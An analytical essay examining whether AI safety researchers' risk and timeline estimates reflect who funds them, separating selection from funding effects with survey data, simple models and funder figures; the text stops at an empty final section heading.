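# Comparing AI risk and timeline estimates of funded and unfunded researchers

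## What it would mean for views to track funding

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. A few wealthy donors fund much of it, and people in the field tend to think the danger is larger and nearer than other AI researchers do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the AI safety field, asked attendees a similar question. The median was 25% among the 59 who agreed to share their answers (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 2026).

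Part of that gap comes from the questions. The machine learning authors had to assume that human-level AI will exist and say how it would turn out in the long run. The summit's attendees gave a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. But the 2023 survey also included three other versions of the question, and the medians were still only 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the two groups. The donors think AI may be catastrophic, and many of the researchers live on the donors' money and agree with them. That looks suspicious, though several innocent processes would produce the same pattern.

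### Estimates that rest on judgement

An existential risk estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. A timeline estimate is the year by which a person thinks human-level AI has a given chance, usually 50%, of arriving, and it means little unless "human-level" is defined. The AI Impacts surveys use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The summit survey set a lower bar, AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Someone who expects a few trades to remain unautomated for decades could consistently give very different years for the two.

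Nobody has data on civilisations that built human-level AI, so AI risk cannot be estimated the way a life insurer estimates deaths from mortality tables. People who forecast timelines have more to go on, such as trends in computing power and test scores, but they still have to decide which trend matters and what point on it corresponds to human-level performance. Explicit models have not settled these questions. The ones Grace and colleagues review give median dates from 2052 to later than 3000.

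Estimating risk requires judgement even earlier, in deciding what counts as an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers both subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record at prediction. Some respondents thought AI would play a part in so many routes to catastrophe that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave lower estimates treated the main non-AI routes as separate dangers. The wording of the question can matter even more. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Showing people the odds of other rare events lowered their estimates sharply.

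Existential risk estimates can't be checked against outcomes the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who changes the chance of rain to please an employer will be visibly wrong within weeks. Habit, colleagues and money can therefore influence a risk estimate more easily, and outsiders have little way of telling whether they have.

### Who pays for the work

The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Manifund, a small funding platform, maintains the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which collects best guesses of what each philanthropic funder gives to AI safety.

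| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
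| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Both shares are rough because some funds pass on money from other funders, which the table counts twice. Much of the fall also depends on including the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and had published no list of its AI safety grants by 1 November 2026. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be 62%.

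Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding is growing very fast. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the organisation called itself and Good Ventures "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and invited other donors to correct its blind spots.

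The other funds are less separate than they look in a table. The Survival and Flourishing Fund directed 86% of its 2025 money to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Its money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, until Moskovitz joined him in 2026. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of that year's $63 million main round. Both men also back Lightcone Commons. It therefore makes sense to treat Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the smaller funds that share donors and grantees with them as a funding network.

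The table leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies, university salaries and most government money. These cannot always be separated from philanthropy. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, backed by Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, among others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million from an industry-backed fund. One recipient, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also has philanthropic support.

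### Three groups, none of them unfunded

Almost all researchers have funding, including the professor who thinks existential risk is a distraction and the engineer who trains the next model. The comparison therefore has to be between people with different funders, and three groups are useful for this. Grantees are researchers and organisations that the funding network pays, wholly or in part. Other safety researchers do similar work for AI companies, governments or universities. The reference group is machine learning researchers in general, whom surveys sample from people who publish at major conferences.

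The summit's median of 25% can't be assigned to any one of these groups, because the meeting was for leaders of the field, whoever employs them. It can be used to compare people in AI safety with people outside it, but not to compare grantees with anyone else.

Safety researchers at AI companies have financial interests of their own, which makes them an imperfect comparison group for grantees, even though they work on the same problems without needing the donors' money. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that some of the people his organisation tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company. Part of such pay is usually in shares, which would gain value if people believed powerful AI was close and lose value if they believed the company's product could kill people. Holding shares would therefore favour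 early timelines and low risk estimates. But a safety team gets its budget only while the company takes the risk seriously, which would favour high risk estimates. No one knows which of these incentives is stronger.

Some company researchers have also had support from the funding network. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to the summer programme that became MATS, which trains safety researchers. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the programme now takes around 100 at a time. Berger says that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and that they make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. Someone who trained on the network's money in 2022 and works for a company in 2026 would count as a company researcher, even if the training changed their mind.

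The reference group has interests of its own. Professors find research money and jobs for their students at AI companies, and any regulation that grew out of a fear of extinction would fall on their field. Some conference authors are themselves grantees or company staff. Even the survey that describes them is not independent of the network, since Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it. (That need not have biased the answers, but a critic would want to know it.)

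Grantees range from barely dependent on a funder to wholly dependent on it. A university group that gets 5% of its budget from Coefficient Giving could lose the grant and carry on. Kairos, which runs programmes to bring new people into AI safety, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years. Organisations such as the research nonprofit FAR.AI fall in between. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters and presents the mix as protecting the organisation's independence. It does offer some protection, but less than five unconnected funders would, because one of the five, a policy centre at Georgetown University, has itself had support from Coefficient Giving.

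A grantee's dependence on a funder may be better measured by whether anyone else would pay than by the funder's share of its budget. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, proposes asking whether another funder could become the grantee's majority funder if the main one left. He thinks that for many grantees none could. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. But its staff also say that other money is scarcer, which leaves some grantees with gaps they would rather not fill with more of Coefficient Giving's money. Financial accounts also leave out informal ties. A grantee who works in the same office as the funder's staff and counts them as friends is in a different position from one who sends in a report once a year.

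### Five explanations of a gap

Vegetarians are common on the staff of animal charities because of self-selection, not because the salary changed their views on eating meat. Similarly, people who already think AI risk is high have more reason than others to leave a good job and work on it. The summit's organisers expect their own sample to lean towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve attention.

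Funder selection could make views track funding, because a donor who fears AI may prefer applicants who fear it too. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered about $40 million, describes two scenarios that worry the funder and says applicants may have to connect their proposals to them. This requirement tests a proposal's relevance more than the applicant's beliefs. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% can still write a good proposal on how users trick a model out of its safety training, and the call welcomes people who have "barely thought about" its topics. The filter is probably tighter when a funder seeks people out. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, describes how its staff spot a gap in the field, headhunt a founder and help set up the new project. The staff, who have put more effort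 into this as their own timelines have shortened, seem very unlikely to choose a founder who thinks the danger is imaginary.

Funding can also change views through persuasion, in which people sincerely change their beliefs because of arguments they meet in the field or hear from the funder. The same 2025 call advises newcomers to begin with the section on the funder's motives. Coefficient Giving also supports BlueDot Impact, whose online courses had trained more than 4,500 people by late 2025. The funding brings people into contact with the arguments, and if those arguments are sound, the resulting change in belief is properly called education.

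When people say that money shapes views, most mean pressure. A researcher who depends on a funder's money may shade what they say to keep it, and after years of repeating the claim may come to believe it. The term covers both the shaded statement and the resulting belief. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where an organisation asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He acknowledges that he stands to gain if donors spread their money around, and the question may have been about a budget or a hire. His story is decent evidence that grantees keep the funder's reaction in mind, but it is no evidence that anyone has changed a probability estimate because of it. To limit its own conflicts of interest, Coefficient Giving has since October 2026 had a default of donating any shares it acquires in AI companies to a malaria charity. Its grantees still have the same financial interest in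 keeping its support.

Finally, the people in the field may know more. A plumber worries more than a homeowner about a damp patch on the ceiling because he has seen what comes next, though he also earns money from the repair. Berger's letter gives this explanation a little support. He spent most of his time at the organisation on global health and policy, and at first doubted that the AI work was as important as his colleagues thought. In March 2026 he wrote that people who expected human-level AI soon had predicted much more accurately than he had. He heads the organisation that pays many of them, so he was under no pressure to flatter them, but he does have reason to want its early bets vindicated. He admits in a footnote that extrapolating from recent gains is how bubbles form. Someone who was right about how fast AI would improve can also still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

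These explanations can all be true at once, and they can overlap. For instance, a grant buys time to study the subject, so better knowledge can itself result from funding. Self-selection and funder selection can produce a large gap without the money changing anyone's estimate. The funding effect, by contrast, is the difference between the estimate a person gives when funded and the one the same person would give if not funded. Suppose a grantee says 25% and would have said 20% as a university lecturer. The funding effect is then 5 percentage points, and the other 15 points between this person and the median machine learning author need some other explanation. In practice, no one can observe the estimate the grantee would have given as a lecturer.

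### How much weight to give an estimate

Suppose one adviser gives a minister a risk estimate of 5% and another, paid by a donor with strong views, gives 25%. If funding pressure raised the second estimate, the minister should adjust it down towards what the adviser would say with a different employer. If the second adviser knows more, the minister should move towards 25%. If the adviser was persuaded by arguments, the minister's staff should examine those arguments, which they can read and test regardless of who paid for them.

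Selection requires a different correction. In that case the adviser's estimate is as honest as anyone else's, but agreement among many such advisers is much weaker evidence than their number suggests. If a donor has picked ten people partly because they think the risk is high, hearing 25% from the tenth adds very little to hearing it from the first. The same caution applies to the 5%. Machine learning researchers who become frightened of AI have a good reason to move into safety work, and each one who stops publishing at the usual conferences leaves the reference group and lowers its median a little.

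## How a gap can arise without any effect of funding

A survey can compare grantees' estimates with other people's, but the effect of funding is the difference between grantees' estimates and the ones they would have given without funding. Economists use a short piece of algebra to connect the two comparisons when people enter a programme for reasons related to the outcome, as happens with hospitals, job training and, very probably, AI safety.

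### Splitting the gap in two

Give every researcher two estimates. Y₁ is the one they would state if funded, and Y₀ is the one they would state if not. A survey picks up Y₁ from grantees and Y₀ from everyone else. If E means the average over the group named after the bar, then

E[Y₁ | funded] − E[Y₀ | unfunded] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | funded] + (E[Y₀ | funded] − E[Y₀ | unfunded])

The left-hand side is the gap a survey measures. On the right, E[Y₁ − Y₀ | funded] is the average effect of funding among grantees, and the part in brackets is selection, the gap that would have remained if nobody had funded the grantees. The equation always holds because it only subtracts and adds back E[Y₀ | funded], the unobservable average estimate that grantees would have given without their grants.

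Self-selection and funder selection can produce a gap that funding did not cause. Persuasion and pressure count as part of the funding effect whenever the funding caused them. Better knowledge can fall under either heading, since some researchers knew more before they received a grant and others learned more while a grant supported them.

*The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke's econometrics textbook, illustrates the equation with hospitals. In a 2005 American health survey, people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The average was 2.79 among the 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital during the past year and 2.07 among the 90,049 who hadn't. The obvious reason for the difference is that ill people go to hospital. Hospitals may also do some harm, but this selection could be large enough to hide a real benefit.

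The same could happen with AI. Suppose grantees would have put the risk at 30% without a grant, but working on the problem reassured them and they now say 25%. Their estimate would still be far above the median of 5% among machine learning authors, and a critic would conclude that funding had raised it.

### A profession in which nobody changes their mind

An invented example shows how large a gap selection alone can produce. The inputs are assumptions chosen to roughly match survey results.

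Probabilities near zero are awkward to average, so the example uses log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability. On this scale 5% is −2.94, 10% is −2.20, 20% is −1.39 and 50% is 0. The example assumes that researchers' log-odds of existential risk follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the whole profession, with a median of −2.94 (5%) and a standard deviation of 1.75. About two thirds of researchers then have estimates between 0.9% and 23%.

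Now suppose that only people with estimates above 10% go into AI safety. An estimate of 10% is 0.43 standard deviations above the middle of the distribution, so 33% of the profession is above it. Half of that group, about 17% of the profession, is above the group's median, which puts the median 0.96 standard deviations above the middle. That corresponds to log-odds of −1.26, or an estimate of 22%.

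A donor then funds only people whose estimates are above 20%, who make up 19% of the profession. Half of them are more than 1.32 standard deviations above the profession's median, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.63, or a probability of 35%. The median is therefore 5% in the profession, 22% in the field and 35% among grantees, even though nobody has changed their mind and funding has had no effect. These medians would be the same if the field were tiny compared with the profession, as long as the people who enter it were a random draw from those above 10%.

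Nobody in the example has to be biased, either. Even if they were all honest forecasters making random errors around the same truth, the field would be too worried, because it would consist of the people who happened to overestimate the risk. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* makes the same point about optimism about timelines.

The results depend heavily on how widely opinions are spread.

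| Standard deviation of log-odds | Share of profession above 10% | Median of those above 10% | Median of those above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 27% | 17% | 28% |
| 1.75 | 33% | 22% | 35% |
| 2.25 | 37% | 28% | 42% |

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gives only a rough idea of which row is closest. When asked about the long-run effects of human-level AI, respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 9%, which would fit a standard deviation of about 1.3. But 38% of them gave at least 10%, which would fit about 2.4. (With other wordings of the question, that share was as high as 51%.) No single bell curve matches both figures, probably because people answer in round numbers and many who might have said 8% say 10%. Applying the same cut-offs to the actual answers, which the researchers have published in anonymised form, would avoid the need for a bell curve.

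Uncertainty about the spread makes it hard to estimate a funding effect by subtracting the effect of selection. If a survey of grantees produced a median of 40%, someone who assumed a standard deviation of 1.75 would expect 35% from selection alone and could attribute the other 5 points to funding. Someone who assumed 2.25 would expect 42% from selection alone and might conclude that funding had lowered grantees' estimates by 2 points.

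Much gentler selection than a hard cut-off has the same result, and it is more realistic because people with low estimates do work in AI safety. Suppose the chance of entering the field is proportional to the square root of a person's odds, so that someone at 50% is about ten times as likely to enter as someone at 1%. The entrants' log-odds still follow a bell curve with the same spread, but its centre moves up by half the variance, 0.5 × 1.75² = 1.53, which puts their median at 20%. If the donor is also 1.7 times as likely to fund an applicant at 50% as one at 10%, and favours high estimates to the same degree along the rest of the scale, the grantees' median rises to 34%. A preference that mild would be hard to spot in any one decision, and the grant staff might not know they had it.

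### Arguments met before the grant, and because of it

A natural response is to compare grantees with similar unfunded people. Age, field and seniority are fairly easy to match. Exposure to the arguments for AI risk is much harder, because its role depends on how it came about. If someone read the arguments, became worried and then applied for a grant, exposure is a confounder (a cause of both the funding and the belief), and a fair comparison has to account for it. If the grant paid for the time they spent reading the arguments, exposure is a mediator, one of the steps by which the money changed the belief.

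The same survey answers can support either story. Suppose researchers give the following average estimates:

| | Funded | Unfunded |
|---|---|---|
| Has studied the arguments | 20% | 18% |
| Has not | 12% | 10% |

Suppose also that 80% of funded people have studied the arguments and only 20% of unfunded people have. The funded average is 18.4% and the unfunded average is 11.6%, a gap of 6.8 points. The gap is only 2 points when funded people who have studied the arguments are compared with unfunded people who have, and likewise for those who haven't. If the studying came before the grants and the groups are otherwise alike, the funding effect is 2 points. If the grants caused the extra studying, the effect is 6.8 points, and controlling for whether people had studied the arguments would remove most of it.

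The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this over-control bias. Controlling for a mediator leaves only the direct effect, the part that does not run through it. For AI risk, the direct effect would include most pressure and exclude most persuasion. That might be enough for someone who only wants to know whether grantees shade their answers, but the method works only if nothing else influences both what people read and what they believe. General curiosity about the future could easily influence both.

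Leaving out exposure to arguments can also bias the comparison. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) examines this problem in studies that compare how two groups change over time. A "bad control" is a variable that the treatment can change and that also affects the outcome. Researchers can justify including it only if the treatment did not in fact change it, and omitting it only if it would not have affected how outcomes changed without the treatment. Exposure probably fails both conditions, because grants pay for reading time and people who read more would probably have changed their estimates even without funding. Political scientists have long faced the same problem. In *A Hard Unsolved Problem?*, a talk on this kind of bias, King (2010) listed whether democratisation reduces international conflict among the big questions that social science cannot answer.

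Asking when someone first met the arguments would help determine whether that exposure is a confounder or a mediator, but the answer also depends on which effect is being studied. A student might take a BlueDot Impact course in 2023 and receive a first grant in 2025. In a study of that grant's effect, the exposure is a confounder because it came before the grant. But Coefficient Giving helped pay for the course, which makes the exposure a mediator in a study of the funding network as a whole. Researchers would therefore have to specify which effect they want to estimate. A donor wondering whether its grants put pressure on people needs the effect of the grant, while a minister who wants to know whether a few donors have shaped a whole field's opinions needs the effect of the network.

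Existing surveys measure exposure crudely. Grace and colleagues asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought a lot gave a median of 9% for human extinction or similar disempowerment, and those who had thought little gave 5%. The researchers warn that people may think more about the subject because they are already worried. Another of their comparisons deserves less weight. In it, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, against 34% of those who had thought little, but elsewhere they report a median of 5% for that outcome among people who had thought more. If both figures refer to the same people, they can't both be right. Experiments that randomly assign people to read the arguments avoid the question of whether the worry or the thinking came first, though they can't show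 who would have sought out the arguments unprompted.

### Where the five explanations come apart

All of these explanations fit a gap between the estimates of grantees and everyone else, but they imply different results when one looks at individual people or compares the same people's estimates at two different times.

| Explanation | New entrants | Rejected applicants | People who lose funding | Anonymous answers | Accuracy |
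|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | High before they enter | As high as grantees | No change | Same as public answers | No advantage |
| Funder selection | No different from other entrants until the donor chooses | Lower than grantees, and already lower when they applied | No change | Same as public answers | No advantage |
| Persuasion | Start near the profession's median and rise as they meet the arguments | Lower than grantees only if they met fewer arguments | Little change | Same as public answers | Better if the arguments are sound |
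| Pressure | Rise once they depend on the funder | Lower than grantees, with the gap opening after the decision | Fall, slowly if they had come to believe what they said | Lower than public answers, unless they had come to believe them | Worse |
| Better knowledge | Rise as they learn | As high as equally expert grantees | No change | Same as public answers | Better |

No single column separates all five explanations. Persuasion by sound arguments and better knowledge look almost identical, but this matters little because both are reasons to take the estimate seriously. Self-selection and persuasion differ mainly in what people believed before they entered the field. To measure this, courses and fellowships could ask for an estimate on the application form, although applicants have a reason to give the answer they think selectors want.

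Rejected applicants are probably the most useful comparison group, because they wanted to do the work but did not get the money. Simply comparing them with grantees would still not separate the effect of funder selection from the effect of pressure, since a donor may have rejected people partly for their low estimates. An analyst could reduce this problem by recording estimates before the funding decision, or by comparing applicants who narrowly got a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Some rejected applicants will also apply again, so they still have the same reason to please the funder.

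Comparing researchers' estimates before and after they lose funding can also mislead. If a donor drops someone whose views have drifted away from its own, their estimate will be lower after the grant ends, but the change of mind caused the loss of funding. The comparison is cleaner when a donor closes a whole programme for unrelated reasons. Anonymous surveys can detect people who state views they don't hold, but they can't detect people who have talked themselves into the funder's view. Accuracy can be checked only for predictions about AI progress whose dates have passed.

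### An early attempt to measure selection

Around 2015, AI Impacts tried to estimate the size of such a selection effect using timelines. It mainly compared researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim directly at a machine with broad human abilities, with other AI researchers. The data came from a collection of public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, had commissioned. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the group cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries, then converted each into the earliest year by which the speaker thought human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. The two groups' medians for statements made since 2000 were far apart.

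| Group | People | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The figures are rough, since someone who said that AI would obviously exist before 3000 would go into the data as predicting 3000. The statements also span at least 12 years, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made theirs earlier. That could matter because people tend to predict human-level AI a fixed number of years from when they are speaking. Stuart Armstrong, who had analysed the original collection, found that 54% of the AGI researchers' predictions in the revised data were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. If the AGI researchers had spoken five years earlier on average, that alone could account for several of the 18 years between the medians.

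Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, offers three possible explanations for why the groups differ. AGI researchers may be too optimistic about their own projects, as most people are. They may be close enough to the work to notice something others haven't. Optimists may also be more likely to enter the subfield, and Grace finds it hard to imagine that this plays no part. She considered whether the shape of the predictions could distinguish these explanations, for example, if everyone's expected wait were shorter by the same fraction. But all three would produce similar curves, and with 29 people in the two groups there was little hope of telling them apart.

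AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* tries to limit how much of the gap selection could explain. Several plausible processes, including wishful thinking and self-serving bias, would make AGI researchers' predicted dates earlier than other people's, and few would make them later. If the other causes also make the dates earlier, selection can explain at most the whole gap. That gives a maximum of roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain the differences, and that it "could go either way".

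That concession weakens the argument considerably. The gap is the sum of the selection effect and all other effects, so it sets a maximum for selection only if the other effects add up to zero or widen the gap. Suppose optimists tend to go into AGI research and selection makes the subfield's dates 30 years earlier, but experience of how hard the problem is makes them 12 years later. The gap would be the observed 18 years, and the selection effect would be 30, far above the supposed maximum. The limit therefore depends on whether expertise makes dates earlier or later, and AI Impacts had no independent evidence about that.

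In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, which might suggest that expertise had little effect on predictions. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the result to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, so some people were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

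There is also evidence that expertise can push dates later. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reviews a survey in which non-experts gave a median of 2039, much earlier than the experts' median. AI Impacts had found the opposite order, but its "others" were six people who had chosen to make public predictions, a poor sample of the public. If ordinary people expect AI sooner than AI researchers do, the gap between the two groups can't set an upper limit on a bias that is supposed to make researchers' dates too early, because the gap runs in the opposite direction.

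The difference between AGI researchers and the rest is better supported, because another survey also found it. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, an easier standard than AI Impacts' definition of HLMI. They also asked for the probability that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe, assuming such machines exist.

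| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference participants | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |

The AGI group's median was 10 years earlier than the most-cited authors', and its mean probability of catastrophe was three times as high. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), remarks that AGI researchers might be predisposed to expect early arrival and that they were the keenest to answer. People also choose whether to answer surveys. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased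 questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered, too few to show the views of the majority who had not replied.

Müller and Bostrom describe the philosophers and theorists as often critical of claims that AI will progress easily. This group's timelines were almost the same as the most-cited authors', but its mean probability of catastrophe was more than twice as high. Optimism about the technology can't explain that difference, so what draws people to a subject, or what they hear there, can apparently raise risk estimates without shortening timelines.

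These answers also date from several years before Coefficient Giving became a large funder of AI safety. A threefold difference in risk estimates between neighbouring groups can evidently arise without that money. The AGI researchers are at best a loose parallel to grantees, though, because they were trying to build the technology.

AI Impacts' reasoning works better for the funding effect than for selection. By the first equation, the funding effect equals the gap minus selection. Self-selection and funder selection almost certainly both raise grantees' risk estimates, so if those estimates were 15 points higher than those of otherwise similar researchers, funding would probably account for less than 15 points.

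That limit could still be too low if the network's money has also changed the reference group's estimates. Professors read open letters, teach students who have taken the courses, and see newspaper stories about the research that grants pay for. If this has raised the profession's median from 3% to 5%, the money caused that increase too, and comparing grantees with the profession would not detect it.

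## Surveys of machine learning researchers at large

Most figures for machine learning researchers, the reference group, come from surveys that AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest published results are from October 2023. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for that survey, and they also fund the grantees being compared with the reference group, so it may be a poor measure of what the group thinks. If it leaned towards the donors' views, the group's median estimate would be too high, and the gap between grantees and everyone else would look smaller than it is.

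### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and had working email addresses for 18,459. Of these people, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. Respondents could take $50 or have it donated to charity for completing a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. Grace and colleagues had first offered the money to one twentieth of the list and nothing to another twentieth. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone.

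Taken together, the answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier the 50% date had been 2060. (AI has since reached some of the survey's milestones well before respondents expected.)

On risk, every respondent divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

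| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

Opinions varied very widely around the medians. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues report that one in ten respondents, about 270 people, gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25%. The median among the safety leaders at the 2026 summit was also 25%, though they answered a somewhat different question. A small field could recruit entirely from people who already hold such views.

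### How much the wording matters

The timeline question came in two forms. Half the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached each one. The other half saw three dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and gave the probability of HLMI by each. The chance of HLMI reached 50% at 17 years among respondents who gave years and at 34 years among those who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues assigned the two forms at random, so the form of the question almost certainly caused the gap.

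A change of definition made an even larger difference. The HLMI question was about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents were instead asked about every occupation, and their combined 50% date was 2116, 69 years later, even though an occupation is hard to distinguish from a bundle of tasks. The two questions also differed in what came before them, and the survey team does not know what explains the gap.

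Some of the risk answers are logically inconsistent. A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than the whole category. Yet respondents gave it a median of 10%, against 5% for the broader question. Different people answered the two questions, but chance would rarely produce a difference this large in samples of this size, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. The question format probably affects the answers too. People who had to divide 100% among five outcomes gave the worst one a mean of 9%. When the same people estimated extinction or disempowerment by itself, the means were between 14% and 19%.

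Differences in wording alone can change survey estimates by 17 years. If grantees in one survey expected human-level AI ten years earlier than machine learning authors did in another, the gap therefore couldn't be attributed to funding. Asking both groups the same question mostly solves this problem. But people who estimate risks for a living may be less easily swayed by wording than people who have never tried, so part of the gap could still depend on which wording the survey used.

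### The sponsors and the critics

The preprint by Grace and colleagues names only Open Philanthropy as a funder, and the journal version adds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace and colleagues thank several dozen people for help with the research, including Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, and Alexander Berger, who now heads Coefficient Giving. The acknowledgement does not describe their help, which may have been only a comment on a draft.

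In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several AI researchers complained that the survey had an alarmist slant. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer after reading the questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and objected to having to assume that HLMI will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions included no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior people were more likely to reply because they get less email.

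The survey's results are relevant to most of these points. The three extinction questions did not ask respondents to assume HLMI, and their means were higher than the mean for the question that did, so the assumption does not seem to have inflated the answers. Respondents gave the highest estimates on the question that came closest to naming a mechanism, which was loss of control. Van Erven could fairly reply that "inability to control" is still very vague.

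Mitchell was right about who replies, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But among those who did respond, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was only 48% among people with 20 or more years in their current field. The survey provides no evidence about people who publish at the ethics conferences, who might well give lower estimates for extinction and higher ones for other harms.

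Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told Scientific American that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. In its later FAQ, AI Impacts adds that the team has little incentive to please anyone because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. It also says that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents to reduce bias. The point about easy money is weak, since money may be easy to find because donors like the surveys, and a researcher who shares the donors' interests will choose questions that suit them without any pressure.

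A better defence is that most of the questions date from 2016 and the team registered its analysis plan before seeing the 2023 data, which left little room to adjust the survey to suit a sponsor. The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome also fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, a change that a donor worried about AI risk would not have chosen.

### Who replied, and who did not

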